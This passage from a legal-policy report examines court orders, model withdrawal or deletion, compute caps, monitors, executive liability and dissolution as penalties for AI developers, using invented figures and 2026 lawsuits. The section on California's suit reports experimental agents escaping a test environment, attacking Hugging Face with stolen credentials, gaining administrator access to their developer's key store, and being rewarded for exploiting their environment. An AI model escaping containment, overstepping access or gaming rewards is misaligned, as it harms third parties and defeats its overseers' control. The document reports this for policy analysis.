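Victims and the state could collect only $60 billion from the developer in the invented case, but investors value the company at $300 billion because they expect it to keep earning. A court or regulator can take away some of those future earnings without collecting any money, by ordering the company to withdraw a product, delete a model or stop growing. If the company obeys, an order can also remove the danger, for example by banning an unsafe test that the company could otherwise repeat after paying a fine.

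The threat of an order after the outbreak would deter very little, because the precaution would not be worth its cost to the company even if it were certain to lose its whole business afterwards. Restrictions are more useful against a company that has broken a rule before any disaster has happened, because it still has future business to lose.

### What an order needs

An order restricting a company needs someone with the legal power to make it, terms clear enough for the company to know how to comply, and someone outside the company who can check. Vague orders can fail in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against a medical laboratory called LabMD. The order required a reasonable data security programme, and the judges held that this standard was too indefinite for any court to enforce. An order to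 "test AI models safely" would have the same defect, but an order to keep test systems disconnected from the internet would avoid it, because an inspector could test for a connection.

| Restriction | Source of legal power | What satisfies the order | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court injunction | California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | A specific change, such as disconnecting test systems from the internet | The court, on evidence from the state |
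| Withdrawal of a model | EU AI Act; US export controls | Nobody can buy access to the model | The regulator |
| Deletion of a model | FTC settlements | The company has destroyed every copy | Usually the company itself, on oath |
| Cap on growth | The Federal Reserve's authority over banks | Total assets stay below a set figure | Accountants and bank examiners |
| Outside monitor | Settlements and criminal probation | The company has carried out a list of reforms | The monitor |

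### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a San Francisco court to restrict how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's test environment, reached the public internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board and some 700 went on to attack, taking roughly 17,600 actions. OpenAI has said that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California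 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta rejects the idea that a "rogue" machine was to blame. The state argues that anyone could have foreseen the attack, because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report found that it had missed and failed to act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop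 the tests. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

The attack was one of many incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. In one case they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

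The state relies on two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. California's public nuisance law covers substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, and the attorney general can ask a court to order those responsible to stop. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived its users and the public by promising sealed test environments and robust monitoring when it had not set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. These laws let the state act even though the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but a judge must decide how they apply to a failed AI test.

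Courts disagree on how far public nuisance law extends. In a case that began in 2000, Californian counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in homes. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove it. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could cite that decision, but it does not bind California courts, and Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, not to the sale of a product.

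Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, disgorgement, and fines of $2,500 per violation against each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. As under SB 53, the total fine depends on how the court counts violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $0.4 million |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
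| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user who read a misleading statement | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

Even $88 million is less than a day's revenue for OpenAI, which took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The disgorgement might also be small. OpenAI was not selling the experimental models, and the company as a whole is losing money, so the state would have to show what OpenAI gained from testing them unsafely, which could include the money it saved on monitoring. Unless the court counts each misled user, the injunction is likely to affect OpenAI more than any payment would.

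OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone, Pusateri said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. In that reply, he did not dispute that the attack happened. Pointing out that competitors have the same problem is a weak defence against a nuisance claim, but a reasonable objection to an order that restricts only OpenAI.

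OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. A judge would need evidence from inside the company to decide whether the six-day pause was long enough, and the state says it has struggled to get any. After Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

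### The suit to stop more capable models

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked the same court for a much broader order. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the order would cover systems more capable than today's and would also bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them.

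The groups seek no money. Under the Unfair Competition Law, only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties, and a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. The groups say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

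Their case relies heavily on the companies' own statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. This supports the argument that no payment afterwards would be enough. But a warning about future danger does not prove that a company is breaking the law now, and judges usually limit an injunction to the unlawful conduct at issue. The judge would also need a way to measure whether one model is "more capable" than another. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on internet-connected systems, would be easier to justify and enforce. No ruling had been reported in this case by early December either.

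### Withdrawing or deleting a model

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that ignores the request faces only the Act's usual fine, which is at most $600 million for the developer in the invented case. If that developer earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, withdrawing its models there for six months would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue, so refusing would be cheaper unless the Commission fined it again. A law that relies on withdrawal should therefore set a daily fine for refusal that exceeds the daily revenue the developer would lose by complying, or let the regulator order cloud companies to stop hosting the model.

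Withdrawal from the market has no effect on a model that is not yet on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on July 1. A government can evidently take a leading model off the market, but 19 days is too short to tell whether the withdrawal made anyone safer.

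The FTC has gone further and made companies destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models it had built from those pictures and to confirm this in a sworn statement. By then the company had closed the app, changed its name to Paravision and trained new face recognition models, which it said did not use the pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children.

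These orders took away something the companies had gained by misusing data. An order to delete a dangerous model trained on lawful data would need a different legal basis. Deletion would be a serious penalty. If the invented developer's model cost $1 billion to train, deleting it would cost the developer at least that much, plus the sales it lost while training a replacement. But the developer would keep its staff, its code and what it learned from training the model, and the replacement could be just as dangerous. Deletion is also hard to verify, because an employee can copy the model's weights onto a few disks, and it is pointless once the developer has published the weights.

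### A cap on growth

The best-known restriction on a large company's growth applied to the bank Wells Fargo. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank was fined $185 million in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, also barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and risk controls.

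The bank's shares fell about 9% on the next trading day, against about 4% for the market. The difference amounted to roughly $16 billion of the bank's market value, more than 80 times the 2016 fines. The cap lasted until June 2025, and in that time its competitor JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

Wells Fargo reformed slowly. In 2021 another regulator fined it $250 million, partly for being slow to compensate customers it had harmed, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over further abuses. To end the cap, its managers had to complete the reforms, submit to an independent review and persuade the Federal Reserve's board to vote for release, and they could not pay a fine instead.

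A regulator could copy this by freezing the computing power a developer may use until an outside reviewer confirms that its safeguards work. The freeze would suit a company whose controls have not kept up with its models, which is roughly what California alleges about OpenAI. Regulators can measure computing power, and falling behind competitors would give managers a strong reason to finish the reforms.

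A cap on computing power would be weaker than the restriction it copies, partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could use the same computing power to train a model that would have needed eight times as much at the start. The regulator would have to lower the cap regularly, using an estimate of efficiency that the developer would dispute.

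Checking the cap would also be difficult. Banks report their assets in audited accounts, but no comparable accounts exist for the computers that developers rent from several suppliers in several countries. The law could require cloud companies to report how much computing a restricted developer uses. It would also need a separate limit on training and internal tests, because otherwise the developer could stay under the total cap and continue that work on computers that had been serving its customers.

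The cap on Wells Fargo let the bank keep its existing business. A freeze on computing power would likewise leave an existing model running, so in the hypothetical case the yearly chance of an outbreak would stay at 1 in 1,000 until the developer took the precaution.

### Outside monitors

A monitor is an outsider whom a court or regulator places inside a company to check that it keeps its promises. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement is a useful model for AI because it created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and staff. They could evaluate technical documents that a judge lacked the expertise to assess. The court extended parts of the settlement until 2011, largely because Microsoft had been slow to produce these documents, which other companies needed.

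PG&E, the California utility, also had a monitor during its criminal probation. In 2019 the monitor's inspectors found more than 3,000 dangerous trees that the company's contractors had missed near its power lines. Fires still continued. A monitor can find and report a danger, but someone else has to make the company remove it.

A monitor at an AI company could read the records of what agents did, try to break out of the test environment, and interview engineers without their managers present. That would give the state better evidence than the redacted documents California says it received. The regulator should choose the monitor and bill the company, since a monitor who hopes for more work from the company may be lenient. The law should also require a public summary of the monitor's findings. After the bank HSBC settled a money-laundering case in 2012, a monitor examined it for five years,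 but an appeals court ruled that the public had no right to see one of the monitor's reports.

### A six-month sales ban in the invented case

Suppose a regulator finds that the developer in the hypothetical case skipped the precaution and bans it from selling its models for six months. The developer loses $10 billion in revenue, which is 10,000 times a $1 million fine under SB 53 and 20 times the yearly cost of the precaution.

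Revenue overstates the loss, because a company that sells nothing also spends less. If the developer's running costs fell by 40% of the lost revenue (another invented figure), it would lose $6 billion. With an even chance of escaping the ban, it would expect to lose $3 billion, still six times what it saves by omitting the precaution for a year. A ban of about a month would be enough for each year the developer omits the precaution, because the loss has to exceed only $1 billion per year of omission.

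The ban is a wasteful way to reduce the risk itself. Stopping sales for six months would avoid at most $1 billion of expected harm, but it would deprive customers of services they value at $10 billion or more, which cost only $4 billion to provide. Taking the precaution for six months would cost $250 million and prevent $750 million of expected harm. The regulator should therefore order the developer to take the precaution, and ban sales only if the developer refuses.

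If the yearly chance of the outbreak were higher, at 1 in 100, the expected harm from six months of sales would be $10 billion, and a regulator could justify a ban until the precaution was in place.

### Penalties for executives

A fine on a company may hardly affect the people who made the decision. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the hypothetical developer and will receive a $5 million bonus for releasing a model without the precaution. A $3 billion fine would reduce the value of the executive's shares by about $3 million. Because the fine has only a 50% chance of being imposed, the executive's expected loss is about $1.5 million, much less than the bonus.

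The law could change this by making the company hold back $20 million of the executive's pay for five years and cancel it if a regulator finds a violation. The expected loss would then rise by $10 million, to $11.5 million, and the bonus would no longer be worth the risk. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay and about $67 million of the pay of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran its branches. But it acted only after the scandal had become public.

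Losing pay matters less to a founder with billions in shares, who might care more about keeping the right to run the company. In 2020 a federal regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million. A ban on an AI founder would also have to cover voting rights. Otherwise a founder with special shares, like those that give Anthropic's founders a majority on most matters, could leave office and still decide the company's direction.

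Prison is the one penalty that a company cannot bear for an executive. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), the economist Dean Baker calls criminal liability the simplest way to control AI. He argues that laws already exist for harms such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes, and that prosecutors need only be willing to use them. Civil suits have already named individuals as defendants. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

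Most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, which prosecutors sometimes have. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received a 28-year sentence in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths, and his emails helped show that he had knowingly shipped contaminated food. The Hugging Face attack would be harder to prosecute. OpenAI's report establishes that an internal team saw models reach the internet in May, but not that any executive knew. Some US courts have let prosecutors prove a company's knowledge by combining what different employees knew, but prosecutors cannot convict an individual that way. Punishing executives only for what they knew also gives them a reason to avoid finding out about problems.

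US food and drug law, by contrast, allows executives to be convicted without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and did not. The fine was $250. Courts later used the same doctrine to send two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to prison for three months each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, though prosecutors did not claim that either knew the eggs were contaminated. Sentences under this doctrine are light, since it would be hard to justify decades in prison for someone who may not have known about the violation.

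Britain requires banks to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018, a botched computer upgrade at the bank TSB locked customers out of their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to check properly that a supplier was ready. An AI law could require a named executive to approve every test of a dangerous model.

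A signature alone may not prove what the executive knew. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives of public companies to certify their companies' accounts. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under that law, but a jury acquitted him after he blamed subordinates for the fraud. A better offence would be approving a test without first reading specified documents, such as recent alerts and the results of attempts to escape. Prosecutors could prove this offence from the company's records.

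Personal liability can also make companies more secretive. Engineers may stop writing down their worries if a message could send a colleague to prison, and executives may blame a junior employee. Any reduction in penalties for companies that report their own violations should therefore also apply to their executives, and the law should make it a crime to punish staff who raise concerns.

### Objections to restrictions

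Customers suffer when a regulator stops a company from operating. A hospital or power company that has built its systems around one model may need months to replace it. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened the cap on Wells Fargo so that the bank could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic. An AI regulator could similarly bar new sales but let existing customers keep using the model, or it could exempt essential services. An exemption leaves some of the danger in place, so it suits a model with a weak safeguard better than one already helping someone build a weapon.

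Restricting one company can also help less careful competitors. If all the invented developer's customers moved to another company with an equally dangerous model and no precaution, the chance of an outbreak would stay at 1 in 1,000 and the ban would only punish the developer. Public Citizen and its allies avoid part of this problem by suing five groups of companies at once, but the order they seek would not stop developers elsewhere from catching up. A regulator can limit competitors' advantage by requiring the same precaution of every developer that sells in its market and banning only those that refuse.

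Politicians could abuse a power to shut down a model, since the threat alone may be enough to extract money or obedience. Baker expects the current US attorney general to start a prosecution mainly "in pursuit of a payoff for dropping the case", and would rely on state prosecutors and private lawsuits instead. State attorneys general are usually elected politicians too, so this only partly solves the problem. Export controls give officials particularly wide discretion. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the Anthropic order and related measures as licensing in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. To limit abuse, legislators could require the government to publish its reasons and make emergency orders expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extends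 them.

Judges may not understand the systems they are asked to restrict, though they can appoint independent experts. Litigation is also slow. The lead paint case took 19 years, while developers replace their models within months. A judge can issue a temporary injunction before the trial if the state shows that it is likely to win, but an order written around one test system could be out of date before an appeal ends. The judge could instead prohibit a result that an inspector can check, such as an agent reaching any computer outside the test environment, and have a technical monitor revise the list of required safeguards as the models change.

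## Dissolving or breaking up a company

If fines and court orders fail to stop a company from breaking the law, a state can try to end its legal existence. In *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, Marcus (2026) interviewed Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who used to investigate companies for New York's attorney general. Teachout called "the power to dissolve corporations that engage in repeat lawbreaking" the most powerful tool there is.

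People often confuse dissolution with break-ups and public ownership. A break-up splits a company into parts that carry on separately, while public ownership leaves it whole and makes the state its owner.

| | Dissolution | Break-up | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the company | It pays what it can of its debts and ceases to exist | It becomes two or more companies | It carries on under the state |
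| Who ends up with the model | Whoever buys it, unless a court orders otherwise | One or more of the new companies | The state |
| What shareholders receive | Anything left after creditors | Shares in the new companies, or money from a sale | Compensation, if the company still has value |

None of these measures alone makes a model safer. In the invented case, if the model's new owner runs it without the precaution, the yearly chance of an outbreak stays at 1 in 1,000.

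### Who can dissolve a company

A state creates a US company by granting it a charter, and ordinarily only that state can revoke the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic have Delaware charters, so Delaware's attorney general would decide whether to sue to dissolve either company.

| | Delaware | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general, who may act on a private complaint |
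| Main grounds | Abuse, misuse or non-use of corporate powers | Fraud in forming the company, exceeding its authority, or persistently fraudulent or illegal business | A serious offence against the statutes on corporations, fraudulent abuse of corporate powers, or breach of a law that makes forfeiture a penalty |
| What the court weighs | Whether the abuse was sustained | The public interest above all | Whether a lesser order would do |
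| Who winds up the company | A trustee or receiver | A receiver, if the court appoints one | A receiver, or the directors under court supervision |

In Delaware, the attorney general would file a complaint in the Court of Chancery, a business court without juries. Judges there have looked for a sustained course of fraud or lawbreaking, so one accident would probably not be enough. If the judge revoked the charter, a receiver could take over from the directors, sell the company's property, pay as much of its debt as the money allowed, and give shareholders anything left. The company would continue to exist legally for at least three years so that people could still sue it.

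New York's attorney general can sue to dissolve a business corporation on grounds that include doing business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", according to the New York State Senate's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*. Either side can insist on a jury, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Business Corporation Law*. Public.Law's *Judicial Dissolution* lists the stages for a New York non-profit, from a petition through a hearing to a final order. The court can protect the non-profit's assets in the meantime, and certain transfers are void.

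California's grounds for dissolving a company fit AI accidents poorly. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers has probably not violated the statutes on corporations, and SB 53 does not make forfeiture a penalty. The attorney general must also give the company 30 days' notice before suing if it could correct the fault. Legislators who want dissolution to be available should therefore specify in the AI law that repeated serious violations are a ground for it.

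The most a state can do to a company chartered elsewhere is bar it from the state's own market. Justia's *Actions or Special Proceedings by Attorney-General* (2017) describes New York's power to stop people from exercising corporate rights in the state that they were never granted. The title of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists other remedies but not dissolution.

A company can also dissolve itself, but this normally takes a vote of both directors and shareholders. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so they could probably block it.

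Owners can continue their business after a court dissolves their company. In 1890 New York's highest court dissolved the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a trust that controlled most of the country's sugar refining. The trust's owners reorganized the following year under a New Jersey charter.

### Repeat lawbreaking and the NRA case

Teachout argues that existing law covers much of what AI companies have done. Teachout cites the break-ins at Hugging Face and on Australian government systems, an attempt by OpenAI's agents to enter a US Department of Education website, and evidence that ChatGPT's advice contributed to suicides, a fatal overdose and three killings. OpenAI denies responsibility for the deaths and says nobody intended the break-ins. Teachout wants prosecutors to subpoena internal documents and find out who knew what. That investigation has to come first, because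 a state cannot dissolve a company for repeat lawbreaking based only on allegations.

The record of other large companies somewhat supports tougher treatment. US prosecutors often spare a company a conviction if it promises to reform, under deals called deferred or non-prosecution agreements. A company that can expect another deal after its first has little reason to fear dissolution. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) counted 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal enforcement after making such a deal, and 24 of them received at least one more.

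Judges are reluctant to dissolve organisations that also do lawful work. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York. James alleged that its leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives had diverted tens of millions of dollars from its mission, partly to spend on private jets and other luxuries. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas as part of a plan to "dump New York". A bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing because it was meant to frustrate James's suit, according to New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022).

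In *People v. Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am., Inc* (2022), Justice Joel Cohen of the New York Supreme Court rejected Attorney General Letitia James's dissolution claims before trial, writing that dissolution "should be the last option, not the first". He reasoned that dissolution requires harm to the public, while the alleged misconduct mainly hurt the NRA itself, its members and its donors. James had not alleged that the NRA profited from the misconduct, existed mainly to commit it, or could not continue its legitimate work. Cohen added that narrower orders could deal with the wrongdoing and that dissolution might burden the free speech of millions of members.

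Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General’s Bid* (2022) lists cases that Cohen contrasted with the NRA's. In one, a company had tricked people into unfair leases for card-payment equipment, and in another, the company was a front for a paedophile organisation.

The NRA case ended with more ordinary penalties. Cohen barred LaPierre from paid NRA posts for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor (Michigan Public, 2024). LaPierre and the former finance chief had to pay the NRA $6.35 million plus interest (Insurance Journal, 2024). The final judgment also changed how the NRA elects its board and required it to hire a compliance consultant (ABA Journal, *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*).

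A frontier developer that skipped safety measures would find it harder to defend itself on some of these points, because the danger would fall on the public and the company would keep the money it saved. But most of its business would be lawful, millions of people would use its products, and a judge could order it to adopt the missing measures instead. A state would have a much stronger case for dissolution if the developer had already disobeyed such an order.

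### Arthur Andersen and convicted companies

Opponents of harsh corporate penalties often point to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but Ainslie recounts in *Indicting corporations revisited* that the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs.

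In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then little of the firm remained. The state can refund a fine after a successful appeal, but it cannot restore a company whose staff and customers have left. A court should therefore wait until appeals are over before selling a developer's business, and use temporary orders to control any danger in the meantime.

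*Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* takes the arguments for and against executing people, applies them to the accounting firm, and concludes that its "death penalty" was justified.

Andersen failed because an auditor cannot work without clients' trust and permission to audit, not because a court dissolved it. Most convicted companies are less fragile. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of the paper. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 carried on unchanged, 11 merged or were bought in favourable circumstances, and four failed for reasons other than the conviction.

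Prosecutors may have avoided charging companies that a conviction would have destroyed, which would make convictions look safer than they are. Markoff accepts that prosecutors should be more careful where a conviction threatens a company's core business. Still, the study is good evidence that a state can convict a large AI company without unintentionally destroying it, though this is not evidence in favour of deliberately dissolving one.

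### What happens to the model

Suppose Delaware dissolves the developer in the invented case before any outbreak. The receiver has to raise money for creditors, and the model may be the company's most valuable asset. Unless the court orders otherwise, the receiver may sell the model's weights to the highest bidder.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial companions, shows how a product can outlive its company. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section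 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running. The buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Character.AI went bankrupt rather than being dissolved by a state, but a receiver selling a dissolved developer's assets would have similar reasons to keep a popular service running. Buyers in US bankruptcies can usually take assets free of the old company's debts, so the new owner of a dangerous model might owe nothing to people the model had already harmed.

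The weights are easy to copy, so selling them does not guarantee that only the buyer has them. Cloud suppliers may hold backups, and business partners may hold licensed copies. Bankruptcy law lets many licensees keep using software even if the bankrupt owner cancels the contract.

If nobody wants to buy the model, the receiver may stop paying to guard it. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), in which a bankrupt company's trustee wanted to abandon property contaminated with toxic oil. It held that a trustee cannot abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. Judges might extend this rule to model weights, but a statute would make that certain.

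After an AI developer is dissolved, another company would probably use its computers. If the developer rents them, its suppliers can rent them to a competitor, and if it owns them, creditors can sell them. Somebody would have to erase the model weights before the computers changed hands.

Staff would take their knowledge to competitors or start another company together. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that a revolt by OpenAI's employees in 2023, along with pressure from investors, brought back the dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, within four days. A team that close could soon regroup under a new charter. A court could bar particular executives from running an AI company, but it would be hard to justify banning hundreds of engineers who had done nothing wrong.

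The company's debts survive dissolution, and creditors share whatever the sale raises in roughly the order that applies in bankruptcy. Future victims are in a worse position. Delaware generally requires a dissolving company to set money aside for claims that are likely to arise within ten years. An outbreak with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is unlikely to happen in that time, so the receiver might pay out all the money. If a thief then used an old copy of the model to start an outbreak, the victims would have no developer to sue.

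A judge who dissolves a frontier developer would therefore need to add several orders:

- Nobody may copy, move, sell or publish the weights from the day the state files its case.
- The company must list every copy, including those held by suppliers, partners and staff, and give inspectors access to check the list.
- A custodian with technical expertise guards the weights, and the estate pays for this before it pays other creditors.
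- The receiver may sell the model only to a buyer that the regulator approves and that has the required precautions running.
- If no acceptable buyer appears, the custodian destroys the weights under outside supervision. The court keeps one sealed copy, disconnected from any network, for as long as victims or prosecutors need it as evidence.
- Hospitals and other essential customers get a fixed period to switch to another model, unless the danger is too urgent.
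- Before shareholders receive anything, the receiver buys insurance or sets up a fund for harm from copies that may have escaped.

Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company and prevents governments from collecting money judgments, but it does not stop them from enforcing safety laws. The NRA tried to escape government enforcement by filing for bankruptcy, but an AI developer could not easily escape orders enforcing safety laws this way.

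### Dissolution as a threat

In the invented case, a threat to dissolve the developer after the outbreak adds nothing if the victims' claims would wipe out the shareholders anyway. The threat has some effect if the shareholders expect to keep part of the company, as PG&E's did. If they expected to keep $100 billion, dissolution would take that away too. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of an outbreak by 0.075 percentage points, and investigators trace half of all outbreaks to the developer:

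extra saving from the precaution = $100 billion × 0.00075 × ½ = $37.5 million a year

The precaution costs $500 million, so the developer would still omit it.

Threatening to dissolve the developer for violations, without waiting for a disaster, is a far stronger deterrent. Suppose dissolution would cost the owners $150 billion, half the company's value, and the regulator has a 50% chance of proving each year's omission. The table shows the result for different chances that a proven violation leads to dissolution. All the figures are invented.

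| Chance that a proven violation leads to dissolution | Expected cost of omitting the precaution for a year | Is the precaution cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $750 million | Yes |
| 1 in 150 | $500 million | The costs are equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $75 million | No |

A small chance of dissolution is enough to deter a company because its owners have so much to lose. But managers have to believe the chance is real, and the history of corporate enforcement gives them reason to doubt it.

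A rule that only repeat offenders face dissolution also lets a company break the law for a while. Suppose the state dissolves a developer after its third proven violation. The developer can omit the precaution until the regulator has proved two violations, which takes four years on average, and comply from then on. It saves $2 billion, adds $6 billion of expected harm, and never faces dissolution. The state still needs a conduct-based fine of more than $1 billion for each year of omission to deter the first two violations.

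The law also has to define a repeated violation. If each day or each model counts separately, a developer could have hundreds of violations before anyone tells it to stop. A fairer rule would count separate court findings of serious violations and give the developer time to correct its conduct after each one.

Dissolving the company would destroy $150 billion of the owners' wealth to prevent the $1.5 billion a year in added expected harm from skipping the precaution. It would also hurt blameless workers and customers. A judge who puts the public interest first may well refuse to order it. The threat is more believable if the state can instead remove the owners and sell the business as a whole to someone who will take the precaution.

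### Splitting a developer into smaller companies

In the most famous US break-up, the Supreme Court upheld an order in 1911 to split Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, into 34 parts. The break-up was meant to restore competition. It failed as a punishment because shareholders received shares in all the parts, and those shares rose so much that the founder, John D. Rockefeller, became richer. Two of the parts, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

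Standard Oil was comparatively easy to divide because its subsidiaries already had their own refineries and managers. A frontier developer may depend on one model and one research team. If each successor company kept a copy of the model's weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from, and the regulator would have to inspect several companies instead of one.

US courts order break-ups under antitrust law, so the government would have to prove that the developer had harmed competition, not just that its model was dangerous. Even proof of harm to competition may not be enough. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft, and in 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

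An essay in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that restructuring companies has always been central to antitrust law and gives the public a visible sign of justice. Another essay in the same publication warns that a break-up can just move a monopoly to a new owner, as happened with local telephone networks after the 1984 division of AT&T.

Smaller developers would have some advantages for safety. Governments would have less reason to rescue them, and a regulator could shut one down without cutting off as many customers. They might also be unable to afford the largest training runs, at least until they raised more money. But they would compete with each other, and each would fear losing customers if it delayed a release to test a model properly.

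They would also have fewer assets. Suppose a court splits the developer in the invented case into three equal companies that share its customers and risk. Each has $20 billion that victims could collect and causes an outbreak with a chance of 1 in 3,000 a year, or 1 in 12,000 with the precaution. The precaution now reduces each company's expected liability by:

$20 billion × ½ × (1/3,000 − 1/12,000) = $2.5 million a year

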